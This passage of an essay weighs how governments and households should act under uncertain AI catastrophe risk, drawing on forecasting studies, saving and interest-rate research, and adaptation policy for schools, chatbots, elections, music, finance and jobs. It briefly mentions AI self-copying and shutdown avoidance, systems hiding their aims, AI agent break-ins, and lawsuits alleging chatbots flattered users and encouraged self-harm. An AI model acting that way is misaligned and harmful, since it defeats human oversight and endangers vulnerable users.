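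The argument fails for choices that affect the risk. For example, much of the benefit of requiring companies to test AI agents on isolated computers may be a lower chance of catastrophe. A government that assumes no catastrophe will occur leaves out that benefit when deciding whether to require the tests.

It can also fail when a choice doesn't affect the risk. If a catastrophe comes in ten years, someone who spent money on a holiday will still have enjoyed it, while someone who saved the money will have lost it. D therefore differs between the two options, and the odds matter even to a household that can't change them.

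Accumulative risk makes it harder to tell which choices don't affect the odds of catastrophe. One town that replaces its clerks with AI has almost no effect on whether people keep control of their institutions. But if thousands of towns do the same because each considers its own effect negligible, their combined effect might be large.

### A threshold for governments

Suppose a measure costs C and lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp (the Greek letter delta stands for "change in"). L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, which is the difference between S and D. The measure is worth its cost if

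Δp × L > C

If we value each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignore future generations, L is $8,000 trillion. Suppose one official puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, the median estimates of two groups in a 2023 forecasting study. Both think a package of safety measures would remove one hundredth of the risk. By the worried official's estimate, the package lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $16 trillion, while by the sceptical official's estimate it lowers the risk by 0.0012 points, which is worth $96 billion.

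| Cost of the package | Official who puts the risk at 20% | Official who puts the risk at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| $50 trillion | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, yet they disagree only about packages that cost between $96 billion and $16 trillion. One sceptic in the forecasting study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". That is right for cheap measures, but a halt of several years would probably fall in the disputed range, because its cost would include the value lost by delaying medicines and other benefits.

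The example assumes that both officials expect the package to help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI scarce leaves society less resilient. If they are right, nonproliferation could raise the risk, Δp would be negative, and a larger L would make the policy look worse. Enormous stakes therefore can't justify a measure unless there is some reason to think it works.

Public argument is mostly about how large the risk is, but a government needs to know how much a particular measure would change it, and forecasters know less about that. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if something else happened, among the unsolved problems in AI forecasting. They are hard to check because only one of the possible outcomes can be observed. If a government imposes a pause, for example, nobody learns what would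 have happened without it.

The formula also becomes unreliable when L is huge and Δp is tiny, because anyone could claim a reduction in risk that is too small to measure. With the figures above, a campaigner who claimed to lower the risk by one in a billion could ask for $8 million. Counting future generations could raise that to billions.

### Whether the estimates have any foundation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay, they argued that trustworthy probabilities come from past cases or an accepted theory. A car insurer has records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. We have neither for human extinction by AI, so an estimate is only somebody's judgement expressed as a number.

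It is also very hard to tell whose judgement is good. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, held forecasters accountable by having them make measurable predictions with a fixed date, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this method works poorly when the prediction is that everyone will die. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, decades without a catastrophe would barely help to show which was right. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's admission that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

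Even a correct estimate of the odds might not be much use. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't thought seriously about whether laptops and games consoles would supply that power instead of mainframes, so even a perfect forecast would have left them with a bad strategy. In the same way, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a system that hides its aims or a slow loss of control.

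In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that policymakers should make reducing uncertainty a main goal and prefer measures that help under either view of AI, such as mandatory incident reporting. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because they would probably increase inequality and concentrate power.

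One reply is that refusing to give an estimate still implies one. If a government accepts $8,000 trillion for L and rejects a $100 billion package because the benefit is too small, it is acting as if the package would lower the risk by less than one in 80,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments make decisions for many reasons, and that inferring a number from a decision suggests a precision nobody had. But the official still has to accept or reject the package, and stating an estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

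Their own position also relies on a judgement about likelihood. A ban on superintelligence would be a serious mistake if they are right about AI, but it might save everyone if they are wrong. To reject the ban, they have to think they are likely enough to be right, which is presumably why they describe normal technology as the median outcome. Looking for measures that work under either view avoids the dispute when those measures are cheap. In the example above, the $10 billion package is worth funding whichever official is right, but deciding on a $1 trillion package requires choosing between 20% and 0.12%.

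### Asking the two sides to explain their disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The other 11 were worried experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

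The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The researchers then paired sceptics with worried experts and calculated how much each answer would narrow their disagreement.

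The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Permanent rule by AI over a large and prosperous population would not count.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
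| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the estimates. Six of the worried experts lowered theirs, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

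The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, so better data on jobs probably wouldn't bring the two groups much closer.

This is a problem for the plan to reduce uncertainty first, because even the best evidence the participants could think of would leave most of the gap in 2030. But that estimate is an average over answers that would change little and answers that would change a lot. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to such demonstrations than anything available in 2023, although the agents did not show all the abilities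 in the METR question.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts began from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried experts also put more trust in arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that they had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

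The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show which view is more common or which is right. But in an earlier tournament with 169 participants, four months of discussion also did not materially change either side's views, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

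By mid-2025, 38 of that tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, but their shared error is a reason to distrust any low estimate that depended on slow progress, especially since Todd's comparison of later forecasts found that superforecasters underestimated AI most.

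### Newer estimates

More recent surveys use a different threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That is about 800 million people, more than a hundred times the death toll of COVID-19 but far short of extinction. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts how likely AI was to cause such an event, and how their answer would change if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. "Slow" meant that AI remained a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant that it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The conditional figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

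In September the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. The forecasts are the median answers of four leading models to a similar question, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
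| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These experts come from a broader panel than the worried group of 2023, which probably explains why their figures are lower even though the event is less extreme. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Their conditional estimates are the most useful for policy, because they suggest that the risk this century varies fivefold with the speed of AI progress. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by that much, because a world where progress is naturally slow differs in other ways from one where governments slow it.

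An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test by July 2026, sooner than the institute's earlier trend had suggested. This gives some reason to take the models' estimates seriously, but a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The models were also trained on text that includes human estimates of the same risk, so their estimates are hardly independent evidence. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

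Experts and superforecasters agree more on other questions. The median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the two groups also gave nearly the same answers in the spring of 2026 about how much AI would change society by 2040. Nine months earlier, superforecasters had expected less change than experts did. The superforecasters moved further towards the middle of the debate while watching AI improve than anyone had through months of argument.

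### Saving for a future that may not come

For a household, a yearly risk of catastrophe works like a discount rate, which is the percentage by which people count money as worth less for each year they have to wait for it. Suppose savings earn a return r each year after inflation, the yearly chance of catastrophe is h, and money is worthless after a catastrophe. The expected value of one unit saved for n years is

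(1 + r)ⁿ × (1 − h)ⁿ

One unit invested at a 4% return grows to 3.2 units over 30 years. The table shows what those 3.2 units are worth after allowing for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend them.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of 30 years without one | Expected value of one unit saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 74% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.7 |

Saving breaks even, in this narrow sense, at a yearly risk of just under 4%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year, so someone who shares it still has good reason to pay into a pension. The Irish Times headline gives the same 10% but by 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk. Even if the risk stayed at that level for 30 years, each unit saved would be worth about one and a half units.

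The value of savings depends on how much people need the money, as well as on the expected amount. An old person with no savings in a world that survived would be in serious trouble, and a few more holidays in middle age might not make up for it. This is a reason to save more than the table suggests. But if AI made everybody rich, a private pension would add little to a comfortable life, and people would have given up the holidays for little benefit.

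Savings could also be worth far more than usual. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future where AI takes over people's work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. If each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, people have a strong reason to build up wealth beforehand. Whether someone who expects very powerful AI should save more or less therefore depends on who would own it.

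### What people did when they feared nuclear war

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved substantially less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater, though he did not consider his tests conclusive. A later version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), measured the threat partly by the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' estimate of how close the world is to destruction.

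In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod compared 20 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984, using surveys of how many people thought a world war was likely. Where that share was 10% higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving. The effect is surprisingly large, and with only 20 countries, it could easily reflect some other difference between them.

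Evidence about individuals is more convincing. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Gloomy people might still save less for reasons the surveys missed, but three kinds of comparison show the same pattern.

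People who saved less because they feared a nuclear war had less money later, when no war had come. Their fear may still have been reasonable, even though it turned out wrong. But their experience shows that preparing too little for a future without catastrophe has a real cost, and that the people who were most worried bear it.

### What interest rates can reveal

If enough people stopped saving because they expected AI to change everything, borrowers would have to offer them more to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this should make long-term interest rates a useful sign of what investors believe. A standard rule in economics puts the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at

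r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ (rho) is ordinary impatience, h is the yearly risk of death, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. With 1% for impatience, 2% for growth, no risk of death and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4%. Without the extinction risk, but with growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define the benefits of very powerful and well-aligned AI, the rate would be 31%.

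Expecting extinction and expecting rapid growth therefore both raise real interest rates. Chow and colleagues tested the claim about growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the idea on a forum, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

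Some economists doubt the inference. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth people expect. Someone who expects the same goods to become more plentiful has less reason to save, but someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 might save hard to afford it.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes. Borrowing costs have risen since then, but a Reuters columnist linked this to AI companies' enormous investment and to expected gains in productivity. Borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not anyone fears extinction, so a rise in rates doesn't show that investors have become afraid.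 Low rates were better evidence, because they suggested that few investors were acting on either the hopes or the fears.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz advises against borrowing heavily now in the expectation of never repaying, even for readers who are much more worried than the market. He himself thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything people value unless they solve extremely hard problems. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and means to repay it if the world is still there has to prepare for that now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend. Someone who gets the timing wrong could be ruined. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which are long loans on good terms.

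### Careers, children and peace of mind

Mowshowitz advises that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for people who think doom is likely and near. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will feel the consequences sooner than they expect. He thinks using up money and friendships is fun for a week or a month but not for years, and that it makes a mistake harder to admit. He recalls that staff who planned for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them.

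He still recommends saving, though he prefers to call it building up assets, since a person might want the money at short notice if events sped up. Emptying an American retirement account early costs 10% of the funds plus tax, which he considers modest in an emergency.

Most careers have no effect on the risk, so someone choosing between nursing and plumbing can ignore it and ask which would be better if no catastrophe comes. That is still hard to answer, because AI could change either job. Mowshowitz wrote that past predictions about which jobs would disappear had proved wrong, and he suggested staying flexible, learning to use AI well and, on balance, learning to code. His advice to stay flexible has held up better than his advice to learn to code, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

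The calculation is different for someone considering work on AI safety. Suppose 10,000 such people together lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each would have lowered it by one in a million, which in a world of 8 billion people is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average. Few other careers could match that. But that depends on the work helping, and Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more capable. For someone choosing whether to do this work, judging whether it reduces the danger matters more than refining an estimate of how large the danger is.

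Having children doesn't change the risk either, but it means that a child would suffer any catastrophe that happens, so the simple rule of supposing survival doesn't apply. At a yearly risk of 1%, a child born today would have an 83% chance of reaching 18 without a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should have them, because a life is worth having even if it is cut short: "I would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all." For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and parents who loved them went on having more, though most had little choice. Someone who believes it is wrong to expose a child to a serious risk of early death could reasonably disagree with Mowshowitz.

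Putting off children until the experts agree is a risk, because fertility declines with age and the experts may be no closer to agreement in ten years. A couple who postponed children in 2026 and found in 2040 that the danger had been exaggerated might be unable to have any. Mowshowitz would not hide AI risk from children, but sees no use in stressing to them that they may not grow up.

C. S. Lewis gave similar advice in his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". He told readers to live as they would have in the sixteenth century, when plague struck London almost every year, or in an age of Viking raids. They were all going to die even before the bomb was invented, he argued, and it had added one more way to die early to the many that already existed. He thought bombs need not dominate people's minds, even if they might break their bodies. If a bomb was coming, he wrote, it should find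 people "doing sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis, instead of huddling together like frightened sheep.

Lewis's comparison leaves out the fact that no one survives extinction. A Londoner dying of plague could hope that the city, and perhaps some of the family, would live on. Lewis knew this and devoted much of the essay to it. He argued that if nature is all there is, the universe will run down and every civilisation will end anyway, so the bomb only forces people to face a question they had been avoiding. His answer was religious, and readers who don't share his faith may feel that a few million more years of human life would be worth having.

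The essay's advice about anxiety does not depend on a religious premise. Worry is useful when it leads someone to do something about the danger, but lying awake over AI without changing any decision makes no one safer. Following this advice does not mean being indifferent, because Lewis included work among his sensible activities. For engineers who test AI agents and officials who write the rules for them, that work is partly about preventing the catastrophe.

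## What governing everyday disruption involves

If no catastrophe comes, most of the work of managing AI will fall to schools, courts, election offices, central banks and job centres. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort what these institutions can do. It traces five steps from an AI system to its effects: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could hurt people, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Limits on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation leaves those unchanged and acts on the other three, by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

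Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, which is avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, which is defence. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer doesn't know which to trust, which is a remedy.

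Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI, much as flood defences complement cuts in emissions. They describe a cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, measures whether it worked and starts again. The table applies their scheme to six areas where people have begun to act or measure. The entries are examples, and some would be bad policy.

| Area | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
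|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Keep out tutors that do the work for students | Set exams that students sit without AI | Give extra teaching to those who fall behind |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | Bar children from some products | Detect a crisis and bring in a person | Compensate families |
| Information about voting | Have chatbots decline such questions | Link answers to the election office | Let misled voters cast a provisional ballot |
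| Music | Refuse AI-made tracks | Label them | Withhold royalties from fake plays |
| Finance | Limit lending to AI projects | Make banks hold more capital | Lend to sound banks in an emergency |
| Jobs | Stop taxing workers more heavily than machines | Train people before they lose their jobs | Top up the pay of those who have to accept less |

### AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 found a large gain, a small gain and a loss. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial of Google's chatbot in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, a tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an assistant at the University of Maryland.

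The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 12 secondary schools | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
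| Place of the tutor | Teachers built half of their mathematics lessons around it | One click away in daily remedial sessions | On the course website, for anyone who wanted it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial work, often with other software | The same or similar courses without it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD on a test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year on a test | −0.37 SD on final grades in sections of the same course |

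In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goal of each lesson and wrote the opening questions. Pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly replied with guiding questions and rarely gave a solution outright. About 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for.

The gain equals between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, but it looks that large partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. It went mainly to pupils who were already strong, and a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only an estimated 0.06 standard deviations or so. Google was testing its own product, although it paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly half a standard deviation.

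In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Pupils seldom asked it for help, even in sessions where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI, so the extra practice may explain all of them. The programme costs about $15 per pupil a year, so it may still be good value. Human tutoring produces gains of roughly 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars.

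The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed only those students, each would have had to lose around 2.5 SD, enough to send an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant ran their courses differently, or the two groups of 15 instructors happened to mark differently. Across all courses the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

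It also did little to test tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards them, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Nearly three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

By contrast, a larger university trial found that AI tools improved learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, gave instructors technical help to design AI tools for their own classes. Some built coaches that answered with questions, and others built role-plays in which students interviewed a simulated manager. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The classes were mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the trial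 was too small to show which designs worked.

AI tutors therefore seem to help when a teacher plans the work around them and students have to think before they get an answer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports a related experiment in Tennessee, likewise found that the value of AI depended on how the practice was structured.

School systems and universities can act on this, but they need to know how students use a tutor and how they perform without it. Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute. In Li and colleagues' trial, exam scores rose while students' ratings of their courses didn't change. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost asked for a trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Whatever its faults, the trial gave the university a comparison group, without which it would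 have had little chance of noticing a failure.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or assisted suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of making its models flatter users and seem emotional to keep people using them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

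OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. But the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that version in October and reported that some protections didn't work as intended.

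The states are relying on consumer protection law, which lets them concentrate on whether OpenAI misled the public. Proving that is usually easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, as they might have to in an ordinary claim for damages. But a company might respond to a charge of deception by promising less, without making its product safer. Texas, which filed its own suit on 23 October, wants restrictions as well as honest advertising. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require a court-appointed expert's approval for new models.

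Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of a fine as avoidance because it deters later offences, even though the fine itself comes after the harm. The sums involved can be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young users of its social media platforms, and to stronger protections for children.

Courts and regulators don't have a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. Terrible transcripts show that the chatbot can fail, but not whether it raises or lowers the number of suicides. OpenAI has records that could help answer that question. The public will probably learn of failures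 from bereaved families unless an independent group gets protected access to those records and can check how often the chatbot responds badly and whether a new model is worse than the last.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7% and 8%, which means existing technology could have avoided much of the error.

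Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Such errors could reach many people. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. But the test counted bad answers, so it doesn't show whether any votes were lost. A voter who is told the wrong closing time for the polls may check it elsewhere or arrive early enough that the mistake doesn't matter.

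Wrong chatbot answers about voting are among the easier problems to monitor because the correct answers are public. Election offices could give AI companies current information in a standard format, and testers could ask chatbots the same questions every week before an election. Election officials don't know how many people received a wrong answer, but the companies could estimate the number from their records. Waiting for complaints would miss many failures because a voter who was turned away might not think to blame a chatbot.

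### AI-made music

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI-made music would be well under 1% of all streams.

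Streaming services typically divide a pool of money among rights holders by their share of plays. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks and have software play them around the clock. Each fake play slightly reduces everyone else's share, so musicians can lose income to songs nobody hears. Deezer says it pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent, which prevents much of this loss without a ban on AI music.

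AI-made songs have therefore arrived in large numbers without attracting much listening, at least on a service that labels them and doesn't promote them. It is unclear from the figures how much those policies contributed, because listeners might have ignored most of the songs anyway. Comparing Deezer with a similar service that has neither policy would help. Deezer's count also includes only the tracks its software recognises. If music generators began producing songs the software missed, the reported share of AI music would fall, and this detection failure would look like success in limiting AI music. Regularly testing the software on songs of known origin could reveal the problem.

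### Borrowing to build AI

AI could cause financial trouble as easily by falling short of expectations as by succeeding. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud computing companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls.

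In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in extra sales, and its shares may rise, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company fails to find enough paying customers, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a major buyer. Lenders who thought they had spread their risk between the two companies find that both are in trouble.

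The Bank of England can make British banks hold more capital to absorb losses, and it can test how they would cope with a crash. It has much less power over foreign companies, bond investors and private lenders. Regulators particularly need to know who would bear the losses if data centres earned less than their owners expect, but opaque financing hides this. Defaults would reveal the problem too late. A stress test that traced one large failure through banks, insurers and pension funds could find some of the weak points earlier, but only where regulators had data.

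### People who lose their jobs

A remedy can in principle fully offset a harm. Bernardi and colleagues mention that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. Earlier programmes for displaced workers have been far less generous, and their results are mixed.

**Wage insurance** pays people who have to accept a lower wage in a new job. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It covered half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. In a 2024 study, the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. In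 a randomised Canadian experiment in the 1990s, a more generous supplement raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points.

**Retraining** is more popular with politicians than the evidence justifies. In a large American experiment across 28 areas, offering people government-funded training did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months, although one-to-one help from employment staff did. But in randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, training for jobs that local employers were trying to fill raised earnings by 12% to 34%. These programmes screened applicants and served low-paid workers, so they may not work as well for a laid-off accountant.

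Another study by Hyman found that workers who retrained after losing their jobs to trade earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't retrain, but that their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. It might disappear sooner with AI, which could learn the new job while the worker is still training for it. This favours short courses tied to a vacancy.

**Taxes on AI firms** could pay for either kind of help and might also slow the replacement of workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no better, because the machine is taxed less. Narrowing that gap is easier to defend than a special tax on AI, which would also fall on tools that help people do their jobs. Firms may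 also pass a special tax on to their customers. When France introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by about the same amount.

Legislatures would have to create all of these schemes and decide who qualifies. The American trade programme required officials to find that trade had contributed to a job loss. Proving that AI had contributed would be harder, since a firm that cuts staff may also face high interest rates or weak sales. Covering everyone who loses a long-held job, whatever the cause, would avoid the need for this proof but cost more. It would still miss graduates who can't find a first job, the group for whom evidence of harm from AI is strongest so far. Officials will notice that a programme has failed only if they follow participants' earnings for several years and compare them with those of similar people who didn't take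 part, since they can learn almost nothing from the number of courses completed.

### The competition for political attention

People who fear extinction can reverse the distraction charge and argue that everyday harms take attention from a greater danger. Few officials understand AI well, and a legislature that spends a session on music royalties and chatbots for teenagers may never get to the training of superintelligent systems. Everyday harms will attract attention anyway, because their victims can sue, vote and speak to journalists, and society can correct its mistakes about them later. On this view, scarce effort should go to preventing extinction, where a mistake could not be corrected. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle this version of the charge either.

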